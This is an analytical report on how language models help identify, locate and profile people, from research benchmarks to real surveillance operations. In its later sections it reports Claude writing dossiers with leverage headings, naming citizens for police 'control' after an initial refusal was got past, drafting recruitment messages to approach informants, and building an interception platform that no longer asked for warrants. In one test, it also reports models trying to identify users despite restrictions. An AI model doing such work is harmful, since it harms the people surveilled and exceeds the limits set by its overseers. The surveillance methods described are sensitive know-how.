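*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) found a sharper contrast. Wen and Li had a model write 822 fictional interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and linked to pages about their work. The five best model configurations identified 47 to 48% of these people. But when Wen and Li tried to identify the participants in 1,250 real interviews from Anthropic's collection, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The real interviews had no answer key, so the true number may be higher, and the direct attempts used a small model. Even so, much of the gap probably exists because the people behind the fictional interviews had all chosen to be easy to look up.

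### When most of the people searched for are not there

In the Hacker News test, everyone the system looked for had an account in the pool. A real searcher usually doesn't know whether there is a match, and this can make a seemingly accurate system very unreliable. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect. Let π be the share of queries that have a match. Let T be the share of those for which the system names the right person, and W the share for which it names a wrong one. Let F be the share of queries without a match for which it names somebody anyway. Then

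precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F).

Suppose the tanker company tries to match each of 100,000 accounts from a seafarers' forum to one of its employees. Suppose also that 1% of the accounts belong to employees (π = 0.01), T is 0.5, W is 0.02 and F is 0.005.

- Of the 1,000 accounts that belong to employees, the system attributes 500 to the right person and 20 to the wrong colleague.
- Of the 99,000 accounts that belong to outsiders, it attributes 0.5%, or 495, to an employee who has nothing to do with them.
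- The company receives 1,015 names, of which 500 are right, so precision is about 49%.

If every account had belonged to an employee, the same system would have had a precision of 96%, because a larger share of the accounts would have had a correct match.

| Share of accounts with a match | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50,000 | 2,000 | 96% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 650 | 88% |
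| 1% | 500 | 515 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 50 | about 500 | 9% |

The company could require more confidence before it accepts a name. To get back to 90% precision in the 1% case without losing any correct names, it would have to cut false alarms from one in 200 outsiders to about one in 2,800. In practice, a stricter threshold also loses some correct names.

Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one query in 10,000 had a match, their system could still find at least 9% of the matchable people at 90% precision. That estimate rests on about 5,000 test queries that had no match. With matches this rare, a single false alarm would have pushed the calculated precision below 5%, so there must have been none at the threshold they used. But zero false alarms in 5,000 queries is compatible with a true rate as high as about one in 1,700, and at that rate more than 98% of the names the system returned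 would be wrong. The researchers present the result as a conjecture and warn that estimates vary widely when matches are rare. Settling the question would take a much larger test.

They also argue that a careful system should make no more wrong guesses on ordinary internet users than on their test subjects. That may be true of the false-alarm rate, F, but precision could still differ because it also depends on π, which the test fixed at 100% and a real searcher doesn't know.

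The same caution applies to the confidence scores in other studies. For six configurations, Wen and Li found that keeping only the names a model marked as high-confidence raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. That is a large improvement for almost no effort, but every interview in their study described someone who could be found. The scores also mean different things from model to model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, names marked "high" were right 44% of the time and names marked "very high" 97%, so a user would have to test each model before relying on its labels.

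Base rates matter most to someone searching a whole population. If the company already knows from a photograph that the writer works on one of its ships, the chance of a match (π) is close to 100% and the system's answer is much more trustworthy. The company also saves money because it needs fewer searches. By contrast, if 1% of accounts have a match and the system finds half of those, it takes an average of 200 searches to get one right name. At $1 to $4 a search, that costs $200 to $800, and the system names about one innocent person for every person it identifies correctly.

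### Linking accounts in a protest movement

A security service watching a protest may have many accounts from several platforms and want to know which belong to the same person before it looks for real names. Anthropic designed its 200-task test on simulated protesters around this problem. The posts imitate activity on WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook. The tasks have three levels of difficulty. In the harder ones, less evidence connects the accounts and the invented protesters are more careful.

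The models had to link the accounts and then classify the people behind them as targets of interest, close associates of a target, or part of the background. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did best at both. On linking, it also came closest to the highest possible score, which was below 100% because some accounts could not be connected from the evidence. An open-weight model did about as well as the leading models on the easier linking tasks but fell behind on the hard ones. This fits the other evidence that careful people are harder to identify.

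A model wrote all the posts, and Anthropic concedes that they contain repetitive and unnatural phrasing. Real protesters use in-jokes, share phones and post photographs without comment. Anthropic therefore uses the scores to compare models, not to measure how they would do on a real movement. In the second task, the test's designers also decided in advance who counted as a target. In a real protest, an intelligence service would have to decide that itself. The decision is political, so a model can't be right or wrong about it in the same sense.

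Anthropic compares 2.5 hours of human reading with 11 minutes for Mythos Preview on the median task, which contains about 37,000 words. The ratio of nearly 14 to 1 understates the difference in one respect, because the 11 minutes cover the model's full assessment, while an analyst would still have to link and classify the material after reading it.

But the ratio leaves out the work of obtaining the posts and checking the result. Obtaining posts from private WhatsApp groups may mean seizing a phone or recruiting a member. Suppose an analyst would need six hours for the whole job, and that checking the model's version takes an hour. The analyst can then handle six cases in the time one used to take. An analyst who spends only five minutes checking each result can handle 72, but will pass on most of the model's mistakes. Anthropic did not measure how many mistakes an analyst would make over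 those six hours, or how many of the model's mistakes an hour of checking would catch.

### Cheaper than people, or better?

Lermen and colleagues argue that models threaten anonymity mainly by reducing the cost of identifying people. In their view, models rely on the same clues that a skilled investigator would notice, but hiring an investigator to identify ordinary people was too expensive. If so, models have weakened the protection that this expense provided, known as practical obscurity, but someone whom a skilled investigator couldn't have identified from their posts is still safe.

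The argument is plausible for the kind of clues they studied. A person given an employer, a city and an unusual hobby will arrive at the same name as a model. However, they did not have investigators attempt the task, so their statement that it would take a person hours is an estimate. Thees and colleagues had no human comparison either, but they cite an earlier experiment by Staab and colleagues, in which models inferred traits such as location and income about 100 times more cheaply and 240 times faster than people did. Guessing someone's income is much easier than finding their name, so those ratios may not apply to identification.

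Newer evidence suggests that models can also name an author from a single text, which hardly any investigator could do. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models who wrote a text without giving them web access, a list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing, so the models had to rely on what they remembered from training. The most striking test used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had ever been public. One of the researchers, the conference's former programme co-chair, had lawful access to them and ran the test himself. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. On a sample of 2,000, giving the model the conference's public list of reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to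 76%, even though some of the reviewers were not on the list.

A well-connected researcher might recognise a few colleagues from their writing style or pet objections, but nobody knows the writing of all 3,342 people who wrote these reviews. The researchers did not ask any humans to try. In a related test, described in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave twenty graduate researchers the titles and abstracts of papers along with lists of possible authors. The participants ranked the true author first in only 11% of cases. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 read the titles and abstracts of 34 other papers and suggested two researchers who worked on each problem. At least one of the two was an author in 53% of cases. The gap is large, but the percentages can't be compared directly because the model had two guesses and could name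 any co-author, while the humans had a list to choose from.

Some of the model's success came from obvious clues that an investigator would also notice, such as reviewers citing their own work. When Desai and colleagues tested Fable 5.2 on newly published reviews from other journals, it named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who did not. Its success with the second group is harder to explain as ordinary detective work, although subject matter probably helped as well as style.

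In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named her as the author of 125 unpublished words about a television series, and later recognised a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) describes a replication by its writer Tom Chivers, who used a passage from his 2019 book. This is weaker evidence because the book may have been in the model's training data.

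This kind of recognition works only on people whose writing a model has seen a lot of. Piper also tried it on friends who had published little under their own names. The model failed to identify them, and several times it named someone else in the same circle of friends. She suggests that friends pick up one another's writing habits, so even a wrong guess can point to the right circle. An investigator who believed such a guess would suspect a friend of the real author, and the mistake would look convincing.

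On Reddit, Desai and colleagues found the same dependence on exposure. Fable 5.2 identified the account behind 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the previous year, 13% of those by people with 1 to 50 posts, and 2% of those by people with none. Its overall rate was 31%, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. On accounts that Fable 5.2 described as only a little familiar, giving it more time to reason raised its success rate from 8% at the lowest setting to 38% at the highest.

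Fable 5.2's stated confidence made its mistakes fairly easy to filter out. On the public texts, it was at least 25% confident in a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Only 0.3% of all its answers were both wrong and given with at least 80% confidence. The texts included many authors the model did not know, so the base-rate problem affects this result less than it affects tests in which every person has a match. But the researchers chose the proportion of well-known writers, and a police office looking at ordinary residents' posts would find far fewer.

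How much models help also depends on who is searching. A government can often order a company on its own territory to reveal who owns an account, and the answer will be more reliable than a model's guess. Models help a government more when the account is on a foreign platform or the writer lives in exile. A stalker or a private company usually has no power to demand records, so a model may give them, for a few dollars, a search they would never have hired an investigator to do.

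Lermen's blog post *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* suggests that people who post under a pseudonym ask whether a team of smart investigators could work out who they are from what they have written. If so, a model probably can too. This test is sensible for someone who has published little under their own name, but it is now too lenient for a prolific writer, because a model that has read the writer's other work may be able to identify them from a post that would give the investigators no clues.

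## Can models work out where people are and how they live?

Once the police office in the earlier examples knows who wrote a post, it might still want to know where that person took a photograph, which part of a city they live in, and where they go on an ordinary day. Anthropic has measured how well models work out where photographs were taken and how well they infer people's home areas from their writing. There is much less evidence on how well models work out people's routines, which is the subject of pattern-of-life analysis. No public study appears to have tested a model on the whole job, or timed analysts doing it with and without one.

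### Placing a single photograph

A photograph's file can contain the coordinates of where it was taken. When it doesn't, an investigator has to work from what the picture shows, such as road markings or shop signs. Anthropic gave models 6,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. It had coordinates for all of them but withheld them from the models, and it gave the models no search engine or other tools. It left out images that nobody could place, such as drawings and extreme close-ups.

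| | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| GeoGuessr players, Champion Division (other images) | 151 km | – |
| GeoGuessr players, Master Division (other images) | 174 km | – |
| GeoGuessr players, Gold Division (other images) | 1,714 km | – |

Half of Mythos Preview's guesses were within 37 km of the right spot, which is often enough to identify the city. Nearly a quarter were within 1 km, close enough to search on foot. The share within 1 km matters more to someone trying to find a person, and it does not always correspond to the median error. An open-weight model had nearly the same median error as Sonnet 5 but placed 16.7% of the photographs within 1 km.

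Anthropic credits better vision and more knowledge of the world for the Mythos models' large improvement over Opus 5. One photograph showed the Stags Head, a pub in Cape Town, and Mythos 5 located it correctly. A more famous pub of the same name in New Zealand misled the other two models. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, and Opus 5 answered Melbourne.

The human figures come from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of a Google Street View scene on a map. Anthropic had no human results for its own photographs, so it used published results from 458 matches. Players in the game's Champion Division are the top 0.01%. Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman performance on outdoor photographs.

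That may be true, but the comparison is only a proxy because the players and the models looked at different images. Street View shows whatever lies along a road, which is often nothing memorable, while people tend to upload photographs of things worth seeing. This probably made the models' task easier. But the players could turn around and move along the street, which gave them more information than one still image. The type of image matters. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, tested 25 older models and found that they did poorly on generic street-level images but reached 61% accuracy on images resembling social media posts.

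Another limitation of the test is that an intelligence agency without a model would use its own analysts, not GeoGuessr players. Those analysts can search for matching images, compare satellite pictures and spend a whole day on one photograph. The test is therefore good evidence of what models can do but very weak evidence of uplift.

The Flickr photographs were already public, so a model might have memorized some of them during training. Anthropic repeated the test with photographs newer than the models' training data and got a similar spread of results, so memorization is unlikely to explain much of the success.

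Someone trying to locate a photograph usually has more than the image. In *AI Knows Where You Are*, Wang, Shao and Kim (2025) tested models on Korean street scenes with and without captions. Captions with revealing details raised accuracy substantially, and the kind of information a model received mattered more than the model's size. Models also guessed major cities too often, so they may be less accurate on photographs from small towns than on average.

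### Finding a home area from someone's writing

For its text test, Anthropic used GeoText, a research collection of tweets from 2010 with coordinates attached. Anthropic treated the centre of the small cluster of points where each user had sent most of their tweets as their home, though it could instead be an office or a college library. Anthropic removed users without a clear cluster, which left 1,697. The models read a week of each user's tweets, without the coordinates, and could use a restricted search tool.

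The median error was 20.1 km for Mythos Preview, 21.7 km for Opus 5 and 31.3 km for Sonnet 5. Always guessing New York City, where an unusually large share of the users lived, gave a median error of 727 km. The models therefore learned a lot from the posts, but an error of 20 km usually means they found the right metropolitan area but not the right neighbourhood. At a density of 2,000 people per square kilometre, a circle with a radius of 20 km would contain about 2.5 million people, while one with a radius of 1 km would contain about 6,300.

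Only 135 users, or 8%, were within 1 km of a guess that at least one of the six models made reliably. Anthropic looked at how the models had found them:

- 95 had given their location away by mentioning a student residence, a named venue, a street or something similar.
- 17 had never been so explicit, but their dialect, local television, transport lines or sports teams were enough.
- 23 were mostly lucky guesses, in which the model picked the centre of a city and the user happened to live nearby.

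Without the lucky guesses, the share falls to 6.6%. A searcher with only one model would probably find fewer people, since the 135 combine the successes of all six models. The 17 users located from subtle clues are the most worrying, because they could hardly have known what to leave out, but they make up just 1% of the total. The users had also let Twitter attach coordinates to their posts, so they were not hiding where they lived. More guarded users would probably be harder to find, as they were in the tests of deanonymisation.

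GeoText has been available since 2010, so Anthropic checked whether the models had memorised it by giving them the pseudonyms of 185 other users, without any posts, and asking where those users lived. No model could place them, and the median errors of 800 to 2,000 km were worse than always guessing New York. This is good evidence that the models had not learned a list of users and locations, but they might still recognise particular tweets, since the check included none. To prevent cheating through search, a monitor blocked any query that included a pseudonym or copied a run of words from a post. The search logs contained no attempts to find GeoText.

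Anthropic also restricted attempts to identify the users by name and did not let the models build up a file on someone over several rounds. It suspects that without these limits models would do better and the gap between strong and weak models would widen, but it has been cautious about testing this. The models regularly tried to identify people anyway. One user's memorial post for their grandmother included her surname, and two models searched genealogy records for it. This led them to the family's metropolitan area, but their guesses were 87 to 95 km from the user's home.

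### Why a few sightings single out one person

Pattern-of-life analysis usually starts from location records, which may come from a phone network, an app or a company that sells them. The seller often replaces names with random identifiers and describes the data as anonymous. Replacing the names offers little protection, because hardly anyone else is in the same places at the same times as you.

Suppose a dataset covers N people, and that the chance of any other person being in the same place as you in a given half-hour is q. If a searcher knows of m unrelated sightings of you, the expected number of other people who match all of them is

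(N − 1) × qᵐ.

With 100,000 people and a q of 1 in 2,000, one sighting leaves about 50 other candidates. Two sightings leave an average of 0.025, so there is usually nobody else. A larger population adds little protection. Among 60 million people, two sightings would leave about 15 others, but a third would reduce that to less than 0.01.

*How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi, 2025) measured this using 75 days of phone records from 100,000 people in Japan. The records gave locations to within a 500-metre square and times to the nearest half-hour.

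| What the searcher knows | People it singles out |
|---|---|
| One time-stamped location | 13% |
| Two time-stamped locations | 97% |
| Home and workplace | 68% |
| Home, workplace and one other regular place | 91% |
| Home, workplace and two other regular places | 98% |

One sighting was sometimes enough to identify a person because some places were almost empty. Home and workplace uniquely identify fewer people than two time-stamped sightings do, partly because many people from the same suburb work in the same business district. The simple formula assumes that sightings are independent, so it doesn't account for this overlap.

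The publisher of the Japanese data had also disguised the city and the dates. Mishra and colleagues identified the city as Nagoya and the first day as 15 September 2019 by comparing the data with public population figures, public holidays and a typhoon that had kept people at home.

Other datasets give similar results. Thees and colleagues cite an earlier study in which four time-stamped locations singled out 95% of 1.5 million phone users. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, found that four locations still singled out up to 93% of people in country-scale data, where records were accurate only to about a square kilometre and an hour.

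A searcher who has singled out a trace still needs something that connects it to a named person, such as an address register or a post about a restaurant visit. Thees and colleagues automated this step in their Swiss experiment, using three weeks of simulated records around volunteers' real homes and workplaces. People in a public residential register were easier to name, and the system was more cautious about those who lived in blocks of flats, where many residents share an address.

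The system named 72% of the volunteers who could be identified from public information, or 42% of all volunteers. Thees and colleagues compare the 72% with a 2007 study that named about 5% of 172 drivers from GPS records and a telephone directory. The 42% is a fairer comparison, because the older study also counted people whom nobody could have found. The improvement is still large, but it reflects better maps and more personal information online as well as better models. The experiment did not test a version without a model, so the models' share of the improvement is unknown.

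Once a trace is linked to a name, every other record in it can help show how that person lives. The records might show where a local politician regularly eats, or when they take a child to football. The Swiss experiment did not test whether a model could interpret such details, because the researchers made up the volunteers' leisure stops to make their homes and workplaces harder to find.

### Reading a routine

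Most research on models and human movement has purposes other than surveillance. The survey *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026) divides the field into travel planning, generating artificial journeys, simulating populations, predicting movement and interpreting it. Prediction and interpretation are relevant to surveillance, though researchers usually study them to improve transport or public health. IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, supported *BeSTAD* (2025), a method for detecting unusual movement. Test data can be very limited. For example, *IBAD* (2026), which addresses the same problem, built a benchmark from the records of just 70 people around Beijing.

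*MobQA* (Asano, Kasuga and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of interpretation. It gave models lists of times and coordinates from real GPS records and asked three kinds of questions. One kind asked for a fact in the list, such as where the person was at 10:15. Gemini 2.0 answered 99% of these correctly when the list covered a single day and 86% when it covered a week. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 81% to 55%, probably because a week contains many more similar entries.

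Other questions asked what the movements meant, such as whether someone was on a bus or what kind of place they were visiting. With five answers to choose from, the commercial models got 29 to 51% right, compared with 20% for guessing. They did worst at describing a routine or explaining why a day was unusual. Another model scored most of these answers between 2 and 3 out of 5.

These results probably understate what an agency could do now. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones should handle long lists more reliably. Asano and colleagues also shifted the coordinates to protect the participants, so a model could not look up whether a stop was a school or a supermarket. An agency with the real coordinates could check this on a map.

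The University of Virginia tested whether 13 models could describe features of time series, which are measurements taken at regular intervals, such as a rising trend or a sudden drop. The tests are therefore less relevant here than their connection with intelligence analysis suggests. Models given a chart did best, and those given the numbers as text did worst. Longer reasoning often made the answers less reliable, although it had helped models match Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn pages.

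*BEDTime* (Sen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2025) gives the detailed results and extends the tests to 17 models. GPT-5.4-mini picked the right description of a stock price from four options 61% of the time when given the numbers and 73% when given a chart. On one set of artificial data, a chart raised its score from 76% to 98%, so the format of the data can matter a great deal. But none of the tests involved a person moving between places. Each series contained a single quantity, such as a price or a newborn's heart rate, and the researchers had removed the timestamps.

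Evidence from real surveillance systems does not show how accurate models' conclusions about people are. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a platform that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, but that number measures the platform's coverage, not its accuracy.

### Leaving the calculations to ordinary software

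An organisation can use conventional programs, without a language model, to reduce thousands of raw coordinates to a short table of places, arrival times and durations. *HoWDe* (2025) describes how such programs find periods when a phone stayed within a small area, group repeated visits to the same place, and infer home and work from the usual daily and weekly patterns. The organisation can then give a model the table, which is much easier to interpret than the original records.

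Language models are a poor substitute for mapping software. In *GPSBench*, Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) asked 14 models to name the city at a pair of coordinates without tools. The best model was right 23% of the time. Wrong answers were often a famous city in the right country or region. Some models were excellent at particular calculations, such as GPT-5.1, which scored 99.9% on distances, but others were not. An ordinary program does these calculations reliably at almost no cost.

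The model then turns an analyst's question into a database query and explains the results. *From Queries to Insights* (Redd, Zhe and Wang, 2025) tested this on about 800,000 records of people checking in at places in New York and Tokyo. A system that wrote one query and stopped answered 10 of 35 questions correctly. When the same query-writing model was controlled by a second model that could inspect the database, correct failed queries and break a question into steps, the system answered 32 correctly.

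Much of the improvement came from matching ordinary words to the database's categories, since a user may ask about nightlife when the database lists bars and nightclubs separately. Even the better system failed to find the visits to pizza joints, and a wrong query can return a table that looks plausible. The study didn't compare the systems with human analysts. An analyst who writes queries every day could probably have answered most of the questions, so the uplift would be larger for an office that has the data but no such analyst.

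*Towards Efficient and Evidence-grounded Mobility Prediction with LLM-Driven Agents* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model adds anything to predictions of where someone will go next once software has calculated their patterns. The software worked out how often the person visited each place at that hour, how long they usually stayed and where they tended to go afterwards. If one place clearly dominated at that time of the week, the system chose it immediately. Otherwise, GPT-5.4 decided which further statistics to consult and weighed them.

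On phone records from Tokyo, the system with GPT-5.4 was right 71% of the time, compared with 60% for a fixed rule using the same statistics. Some of that gain may come from a final automatic adjustment, because the system scored 68% without it. The gain is also uncertain for people without a strong routine at the hour in question, because the study reports it as 18 percentage points in one part and 6.6 in another. On a second Japanese dataset, where the locations were anonymous squares on a grid, the model made almost no difference.

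A conventional prediction program that the researchers trained on the Tokyo data did slightly better than the language model, at 73%. An agency that already has such a program would gain no accuracy on that data by using the language model. On Shanghai phone records that covered only eight days, the language model scored 33.5% against 22% for the best trained program, though that test contained just 200 predictions. The main advantage of a language model may therefore be that an agency can use it on a new dataset without first training a program.

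In the work behind Asano and colleagues' test, people took about 26 minutes to label each day of someone's movements, giving every stop and journey a place, a means of transport and a reason. At that rate, labelling the 28 days of tracking in *United States v. Jones* would take roughly 12 hours, which Bankston and Soltani left out of their estimates. If software found the stops, a model suggested the labels and an analyst spent an hour checking them, the labelling would be about twelve times faster.

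An hour may not be enough, though, because location records often can't show why someone was there. A phone that is at a clinic every Thursday morning may belong to a patient or a cleaner, and the model can write a convincing explanation for either. To find out which, the analyst needs other evidence, such as a staff list or a conversation with someone who works there, and reading the location data faster doesn't make that evidence quicker to get.

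## What have real surveillance operations gained from models?

The people models identified and located in those tests were mostly volunteers, fictional people, or users whose answers researchers could easily check. Evidence about real targets comes mainly from AI companies, which can examine what their customers typed. The most detailed account so far is the surveillance chapter of Anthropic's September 2026 collection of misuse cases. It covers operations the company found and stopped between January and July that year. Security offices in China and Iran ran some of them; contractors, a consultant in Mali and a commercial surveillance firm ran others. All the operations used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos.

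An operation's gains depended on whose work Claude took over. In most of the Chinese and Iranian cases, it did the work of an analyst. In an operation in Syria it also did the work of a linguist, and in Mali that of a team of software engineers. The table lists the main cases. The last column gives Anthropic's attribution (its conclusion about who was responsible) and, where stated, its confidence.

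| Operation | What Claude did | Reported scale | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese religious-affairs desk | Translated and summarised sources, wrote dossiers | Thousands of investigations a month | Group aligned with the Chinese government; no confidence level |
| Chinese local police and state security | Wrote daily reports, named people for "control" | Three accounts; 10 citizens named in one case | Municipal security bodies; no confidence level |
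| Chinese briefing service | Scored news items, wrote briefings for officials | 15 to 30 or more articles a day | Contractor with government clients; medium confidence |
| Two Iranian units | Analysed tweets, wrote surveillance software | 155,216 tweets; 39 accounts named | Paramilitary domestic security bodies; high confidence |
| Recruitment of informants on Uyghurs in Syria | Profiled people, wrote and translated messages | Over 100 WhatsApp groups, dozens of Telegram channels | Contractor for Chinese state security; low confidence |
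| Malian interception platform | Designed and wrote software | About 25 million SIM cards | Consultant working with the state intelligence service; no confidence level |
| Commercial profiling platform for the Gulf | Sorted people by their posts, wrote fake personas | Pilot stage; more than 255 fake accounts | The vendor S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, or someone acting for it; no confidence level |

### Claude as the analyst

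The religious-affairs desk compiled files on Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan exiles and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Some targets were private citizens, and one taught at a college affiliated with Falun Gong. According to Anthropic, an operator gave Claude sources in several languages, and Claude turned them into Chinese-language dossiers that followed an internal template. The template had headings for scandals and for anything that could serve as leverage over the person. The desk also gathered birth dates, immigration dates and the floor plans of religious buildings. A single operator ran four such streams of work at once.

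The claim that this one office replaced many teams and produces thousands of investigations a month appears only in the chapter's overview. According to the detailed account, Claude did the work of a team of analysts, but the account gives no monthly count, earlier headcount or dates for the change, so nobody can calculate the uplift from it.

If the office produced 2,000 investigations a month, the smallest number that counts as "thousands", it would have completed about 91 on each of 22 working days. One operator working eight hours a day would have a little over five minutes for each investigation, and ten operators would have about 53 minutes. Nobody can check a dossier against sources in several languages in five minutes. So either the office employed more people than the detailed account suggests, or many "investigations" were very short, or most were sent to superiors unchecked.

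The other Chinese cases involved less reading. A contractor used Claude to read 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day, score each for political sensitivity, rewrite it in official vocabulary ("Taiwan government" became "Taiwan authorities") and format the result as a restricted briefing for officials. If an analyst needs 20 minutes to read, score and write up an article, this is five to ten hours of work a day, so Claude saved the contractor roughly one employee, perhaps two. The saving grows if the contractor can sell much the same briefing to several clients, but Anthropic does not know how many it had. Anthropic sees no new capability in this case and considers it notable because the model had become part of a bureaucratic routine.

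A local state security bureau had a similar routine for overseas dissidents and human rights groups, and wrote it up as a manual. The manual may be more useful to the bureau than any one briefing, because colleagues with no particular skill can use it to copy what one employee worked out. The bureau also asked for the meeting point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. March organisers usually advertise their route so that people can join, so Claude probably saved the bureau a few minutes of searching for the march details. The request is alarming because of what it shows about the bureau's intentions, and it would be just as alarming if typed into a search engine.

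Anthropic links the same cluster of accounts to a police academy student, who got Claude to name 10 private citizens for "control" after an initial refusal. The measures it proposed included intercepting people who wanted to file official complaints, summoning them for coercive questioning and monitoring their movements. The model went beyond summarising and proposed police action against particular people, although ten is a small number compared with the other figures and the student apparently supplied the material the names came from. In the same cluster, a municipal cyber police unit used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. Open sources alone could not provide a list of names that the police can act on the next morning, or the facts in a government database that people never posted about themselves.

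The Iranian case has the most precise numbers. An organisation with seven departments and offices across the provinces claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, or about 25 each working day. An organisation of that size could plausibly do this without a model, and Anthropic does not say how many of the profiles Claude contributed to. The organisation also ran a social-network analysis on 155,216 tweets, using records of who replies to, mentions or reposts whom to find the most important accounts in a group. It identified 39 accounts belonging to the Iranian opposition and diaspora.

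At ten seconds a tweet, a person would need about 430 hours, or nearly 11 working weeks, to read all 155,216 tweets. That is not the time Claude saved, because ordinary software has done network analysis for many years and can count the links among the tweets without reading them. Compared with that software alone, Claude probably contributed by writing and adjusting the programs and interpreting a much smaller set of results. It is unknown whether the 39 accounts were well chosen. An officer who followed the opposition closely might have named many of them from memory.

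The commercial platform is easier to judge because it resembles tasks that researchers have tested. Its builders gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each poster's location, political leaning and demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), with a confidence rating for every answer. In Anthropic's test on tweets, models usually found the right metropolitan area but not the neighbourhood. The platform's locations may therefore have been accurate enough to map opinion by city but far too vague to find anyone's home. Nothing suggests that the builders checked the confidence ratings against known cases.

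In another case, an Iranian operator used Claude to profile hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. The operator started with an existing list of targets and had the model add to it from open sources. This is much easier than finding unknown people in a crowd, although the model may still attach another person's details to a name. A patient clerk could do the same work with a search engine, so the gain here is probably almost entirely in speed.

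### Claude as linguist and adviser

The operation in Syria concerned Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people whose homeland, Xinjiang, is in western China. Some Uyghur fighters had recently joined the new Syrian Army, in formations that China designates as terrorist. The operator offered to pay informants who could get close to those formations. The operator worked in Chinese and, according to Anthropic, knew no Arabic.

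Separate software copied the messages from the WhatsApp groups and Telegram channels. Claude then turned them into structured records in Chinese, matched identities across platforms and picked out people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. Some had relatives in Xinjiang, which matters mainly to Chinese security services because they can put pressure on those relatives.

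Claude then drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and advised the operator on what to write next. The operator also had it play an Arabic-speaking "expert" who reviewed the messages for dialect, military vocabulary and likely effect on the reader. The exchanges went on for several days. Anthropic suspects that the resulting documents were meant for a case officer, an intelligence officer who runs informants.

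The missing skill mattered more in this case than in any of the others. Older machine translation could have turned the operator's Chinese into formal Arabic, but a supposed local who wrote that formally would soon have aroused suspicion, and a slow reply might have too. Without a model, the operator would have needed a trusted Syrian Arabic speaker for several days.

How much Claude helped depends on how easily the operator could have found an Arabic speaker. A large intelligence service presumably employs some and could have assigned one to the operation. A small contractor might have had none, in which case Claude made the operation possible. Anthropic thinks the operator was a contractor but has low confidence in that, so any estimate of the uplift depends on the weakest attribution in the table.

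The "expert" review was also a weaker safeguard than the operator may have thought, because the model was checking its own writing and would tend to miss its own errors. Anthropic calls the outreach credible but does not report any replies from the targets, how many people the operator contacted, or whether any agreed to help. The operator also planned to have large numbers of accounts file complaints against journalists who cover the Uyghur diaspora, but there is no sign that this went beyond a plan.

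### Claude as the engineer

A consultant probably based in Bamako used Claude to design and write Lakana 360, an interception platform for Mali's state intelligence service. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls from all three of the country's mobile operators. According to Anthropic, the software can use this data to recognise a voice when the speaker changes SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings and match individuals against the national biometric registry.

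One component of the platform uses a language model to write an intelligence dossier on any phone number. The model is not Claude, because the platform runs entirely on the service's own machines. The case is strong evidence that a model can help one person build a large surveillance system, but it provides no evidence of how well models analyse the data such a system collects. The difficulties of interpreting location records described in the previous section would apply to these dossiers too.

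The figure of 25 million counts SIM cards, and many people own more than one. Anthropic says in one place that the platform "monitors" those cards, but in another that it is "capable of surveilling" the networks. Collecting records on everyone is different from examining them, and Anthropic does not say how many dossiers the service has requested. It also does not say how long the consultant took or how well the software works.

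A state that wants an interception system can buy one from a specialist firm, so the consultant should be compared with that option as well as with the team of programmers that such a project would once have needed. The consultant may have been cheaper than a firm, or more discreet. A project with one builder has fewer people who might leak a document or object to a feature. S2T, the firm behind the profiling platform in the table, became known partly because one of its brochures was among leaked Colombian military files.

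Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain records. At the operator's request, the component that writes the dossiers no longer asked for a warrant, and the platform could keep its data indefinitely. This was grounds for objection, but a programmer or a vendor might have agreed to it as readily as the consultant did. The service got its access to the mobile networks through the state's power over their operators, not from Claude.

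Software like Lakana 360 records information that analysts could not otherwise have reached, so the engineering help expands what they can analyze as well as reducing the effort it takes. A provincial Iranian unit in Qom did the same on a smaller scale, using Claude to write a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times utility and collected social media users' identities, and another tool that connected phone numbers to people. Both Iranian units fed their material into a national case-management system called Arman, where a person's file holds their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts.

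This kind of gain also lasts longer. The Malian software keeps working after an account is lost, whereas the operators at the religious-affairs desk have to find another model or go back to reading.

### How reliable are the companies' accounts?

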